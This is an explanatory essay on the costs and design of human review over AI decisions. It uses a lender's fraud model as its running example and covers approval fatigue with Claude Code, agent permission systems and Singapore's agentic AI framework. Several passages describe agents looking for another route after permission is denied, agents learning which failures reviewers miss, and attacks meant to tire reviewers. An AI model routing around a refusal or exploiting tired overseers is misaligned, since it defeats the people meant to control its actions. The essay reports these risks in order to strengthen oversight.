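Suppose the electrician's lender also finances small purchases, such as phones and washing machines, for about €500 each. A fraud model checks 10,000 purchases and recommends paying the shop. An officer can override this by holding the payment until the customer proves their identity. If the model wrongly recommends paying and no officer stops the payment, the lender loses €500. If an officer holds the payment for a genuine purchase, some customers give up, which costs the lender an average of €100 per genuine purchase held.

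The value of one review is

net value = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of recommendations that are wrong | 4% |
| d | Catch rate | 60% |
| L | Loss from an uncaught error | €500 |
| f | False override rate | 5% |
| M | Loss from a false override | €100 |
| c | Cost of the review (eight minutes at €30 an hour) | €4 |

Of the 10,000 recommendations, 400 are wrong. The officers catch 240 of them, which saves €120,000. They also hold up 480 genuine purchases, which costs €48,000, and their time costs €40,000. Reviewing every recommendation therefore saves a net €32,000. This holds even though the officers hold up twice as many genuine purchases as frauds, because missing a fraud costs five times as much as holding up a genuine purchase.

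If the provider improves the fraud model so that only 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, review by the same officers, working just as well, loses the lender €59,500. Review breaks even when just under 3 percent of recommendations are wrong.

These results depend on rates that the lender knows only roughly. In the original example, reviewing everything gains €51,200 if the false override rate is 3 percent but loses €6,400 if it is 9 percent.

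### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The lender can do better by choosing what to review. Suppose its software flags 2,000 purchases with unusual features, such as a new delivery address, and these contain 300 of the 400 frauds:

| | Frauds | Losses prevented | Losses caused | Officers' time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 flagged purchases | 300 | €90,000 | €8,500 | €8,000 | €73,500 |
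| 8,000 other purchases | 100 | €30,000 | €39,500 | €32,000 | −€41,500 |
| All 10,000 | 400 | €120,000 | €48,000 | €40,000 | €32,000 |

The lender gains €73,500 by reviewing only the flagged purchases, more than twice what it gains by reviewing everything. This gain is also less sensitive to the officers' mistakes. They would have to hold up almost half of the flagged purchases that are genuine before the review lost money.

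The officers are still useful here, because blocking all 2,000 purchases the software flags would prevent €150,000 in fraud but cost €170,000 in lost sales.

The lender could also use some of the time it saves to review flagged purchases more carefully. If twenty minutes per case raised the catch rate to 80 percent, the gain would be €91,500, and the officers would still work only half the hours needed to review every purchase. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". In this example, that is true of the flagged purchases but not of the other 8,000.

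### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average losses, so it can easily miss rare disasters. Suppose one purchase in a million is the first sign of an organised fraud that will cost the lender €5 million. With a 60 percent catch rate, review would be worth another €3 per case, which nearly doubles the gain from reviewing everything. But a batch of 10,000 purchases has only a 1 percent chance of including such a purchase, so the lender's records would probably contain no evidence of the risk.

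Reviewers who check only the flagged purchases also never see 100 of the frauds. This matters more if those frauds have something in common. For example, a flag based on new delivery addresses would miss people who use an elderly relative's details and have the goods sent to the relative's home. Older customers might then bear much of the harm, even though the lender's total losses had fallen.

The formula also leaves out an applicant's claim to be heard. The electrician may reasonably want somebody to consider the hospital letter, even if such letters rarely change the result.

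Officers who see only suspicious purchases may forget what ordinary ones look like. The lender could have them review some ordinary cases each month for practice and count the expense as a training cost.

### Why the law may require review that loses money

A lender doing this calculation will normally count only its own losses. For a van loan, that can change the answer.

Suppose 20 percent of the model's recommended refusals are wrong, and the officers have the same catch rate and false override rate as before. The lender earns €1,500 on a good van loan and loses €6,000 on a bad one, and a twelve-minute review costs €6. Each review then loses the lender €66 on average, because bad loans are so expensive. But a wrongly refused applicant also loses out, perhaps on several months of work. If that loss averages more than €550, review is worth its cost to the lender and applicants together.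 (A full calculation would also count the harm that a default does to the borrower.) A lender that cares only about profit would stop reviewing refusals, so a legislature has a reason to require review.

Some legal duties don't depend on whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Courts hear small claims even when the hearing costs more than the amount in dispute. The GDPR's right to human intervention belongs to the individual, even if intervention rarely changes a decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention the cost of reviewers.

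The law still leaves some room to economise on review. If Article 14 requires only an effective ability to intervene, the lender can concentrate its officers' time on doubtful files. But if a refusal would significantly affect someone, the lender needs an exception under the GDPR to leave the decision entirely to the model.

### The case for less review

People who want less review can point out that checking 8,000 ordinary purchases takes over 1,000 hours, which officers could spend calling applicants who were refused. Honest customers would also get their phones sooner. The argument is strongest when software can check purchases better than people can.

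Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human review with an automatic check. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve many of its commands. In auto mode, a second AI system checks the commands and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use the agent for coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

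The testers also added very little to the automatic check, rejecting only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. By the formula, a human review that catches 5 percent of the remaining errors is justified only if those errors would cause very large losses.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in this result. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. The article also does not report how many safe commands the automatic check wrongly blocked, the equivalent of the false override rate, so readers cannot calculate the check's net value. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead.

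### Four ways to economise

An organisation that can't afford to review everything has several options:

| Method | Example at the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk tier | An officer reviews every van loan but not every phone purchase | A small sum for the lender may be a large one for the customer |
| Random samples | An officer checks 500 unflagged purchases a month | Most individual errors go through |
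| Referral of uncertain cases | The model refers applicants with a 6 to 10 percent risk of default | The model can be confidently wrong |
| Review after the fact | A refused applicant can ask an officer to reverse the decision | Many people don't ask, and some harm is permanent |

Risk tiers are easy to explain and audit because the lender sets them in advance. They work badly if someone can divide a large decision into small ones, as when a fraudster avoids a €10,000 limit by making twenty purchases of €500.

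Referral would help the electrician, whose 9 percent score is close to the 8 percent cut-off. But if a faulty data feed recorded an applicant's income as zero, the model might put that person's risk at 60 percent, too far from the cut-off to trigger a referral.

Random samples can find such faults because their selection doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In a sample of 500 unflagged purchases, the lender would expect about six frauds, of which the officers would catch four. That would prevent only about €2,000 of fraud, roughly what the officers' time costs. But the sample also gives the lender information about the whole system. If the officers suddenly found eleven frauds, the lender would have good reason to suspect that fraud among unflagged purchases had risen.

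Review after the fact costs little because few people ask for it, but that also means it can leave errors uncorrected. Patients appeal only about 12 percent of denials in the American Medicare Advantage plans discussed earlier. This kind of review suits decisions that the organisation can fully reverse, such as a temporary block on an account. It suits the electrician's case less well, because the electrician may already have lost the contract by the time an officer reverses the refusal.

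These methods work better together. The lender could review all refused van loans, the flagged purchases and a sample of the rest, and let anyone it refuses ask for a person to review the decision.

### When AI output outruns its reviewers

Some organisations reduce review without deciding to, because AI produces more work than their staff can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in.

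The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, so the company reached its target after ten months. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

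Reviewers kept up partly by looking less closely:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests had tripled. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

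The company's figures show no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence for the view that much human review was unnecessary. StrongDM, another software company, has gone further, telling its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

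However, a security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may become expensive only when somebody has to change it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would miss defects that surface later and maintenance problems. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI because it had many new projects and no limit on its AI budget. Since the company didn't assign AI tools at random, the study can't establish exactly how much of the extra output the tools caused.

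The managers had set a target for output but none for review. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The lender would face the same problem if a new model let it process 800 applications a day with ten officers. Unless someone decided which files could skip review, each officer would spend six minutes per file instead of twelve.

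### Approving one action after another

AI agents create even more to review, because they take a series of actions and may ask for approval several times within one task. Suppose the lender adopts an agent that collects an applicant's documents, corrects records and sends the decision. If each application involves twelve requests for approval, an officer who handles forty files a day gets 480 requests, or one per minute for eight hours, in addition to reading the accounts.

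People who face this many requests tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most commands are harmless. In the more informative experiment with planted commands, testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

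Many users also turn the requests off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

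Frequent approval doesn't necessarily mean trust. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. This is a problem for tools that use past approvals to decide what to allow in future. At the lender, such a tool might start sending refusals without approval because a tired officer had clicked through earlier ones.

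People pay more attention to some kinds of request than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. Some users may just want something different, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. But reviewing a plan gives them a say in the outcome, while the fortieth request to run a command mostly delays the work.

Experienced users seem to prefer watching an agent (being "on the loop") to approving its steps (being "in the loop"). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. That can work for a programmer who knows the project and notices when something looks odd, but it would work poorly for an officer supervising an agent that sends a letter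 every few seconds.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's steps, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. So people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. They gradually lose track of what is happening, and their skills fade, as Bainbridge warned.

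The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may lead agents to write more of them. Users then find it even easier to approve without thinking, which makes the next round of training data worse. Agents might also learn which failures people rarely notice.

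This is a position paper, and the evidence for its claims varies in strength. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session, but it can't show whether the testers' abilities suffered lasting damage. They might have done better after a night's sleep. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, which requires following a whole plan as it unfolds. I think this is a good reason to doubt that practice alone will fix the problem, but it doesn't rule out a fix through better design. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the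 problem, and answer that such tools help but can't make up for long sessions or a reviewer who lacks the right skills.

Their remedies involve both software and working conditions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes at once, so that the user can see how they fit together. Employers could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or a different task. Planted errors work even when reviewers are too tired to notice their own fatigue. Employers could also ensure that the reviewer doesn't personally benefit from approving the agent's work, and compare the agent's summaries with the raw logs of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues warn, however, that employers could use the same monitoring data to judge staff performance.

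### Asking less often and more clearly

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer gets tired. Its results come from modelling, not experiments with people.

Anthropic's catch rates illustrate how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. If it asks for approval every time, the reviewer stops about 0.3 dangerous actions a day. If it asks about only 20 actions, including four of the five dangerous ones, the reviewer stops about 0.7. People might do better when dangerous requests are more common. At these rates, though, more than four dangerous actions a day would still go ahead either way, so the organisation would also need to limit what the agent can do.

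*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests setting such limits by letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and prohibiting some altogether. It also proposes letting users undo an agent's actions, so that they don't have to catch every mistake beforehand. The lender's agent could correct an applicant's address without approval, as long as the old one stayed on file, but it couldn't undo sending a letter.

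A request for approval should show what will happen if it is granted. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the action a person is judging may not contain the information they need. An officer might sensibly allow the agent to read the electrician's hospital letter, and later allow it to email a file summary to an outside broker. Together, those approvals could disclose medical information. The second request should therefore state that the summary mentions a hospital stay.

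A refusal also has to apply to more than the command that was refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. If an officer refuses to let the agent email the summary, the agent shouldn't be able to upload it to the broker's website.

Attackers may exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also reports Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. This is a sensible way to reduce fatigue, but it makes the software that chooses those actions an obvious target.

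### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has turned much of this into official guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. The framework is voluntary (Mondaq, *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks*).

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) states that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do, but accepts that continuous human oversight of everything is "impractical at scale". It distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

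| Level | What the person does | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | The officer approves each document request, correction and letter |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | The officer approves changes to income figures and all letters |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | The officer approves only refusals |
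| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit later | The officer samples last week's files |

The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For complex work, the reviewer may need to edit the agent's plan instead of accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for approval as well as rejection. The electrician's lender currently requires a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI's recommendation.

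CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. It can also ask again about a command the user has already allowed if a later version looks suspicious.

IMDA also recommends that organisations block actions by default when no human supervisor is reachable. If the lender's officers went home at six, the agent would hold any refusals until morning.

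The advice on auditing reviewers is weaker. IMDA suggests tracking override rates, response times and reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. None of these measures can replace a test with planted errors. If most reviewers approve everything, the one who differs may be the only one reading the files.

Singapore may add firmer requirements. In July its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed safeguards for agents in financial services, which could mean more safety checks before an agent carries out a task (CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026)). In October IMDA introduced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026)). An accredited firm could test the lender's agent and officers together, because an agent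 that makes few mistakes may still make the kind that an officer with 480 requests a day won't notice.
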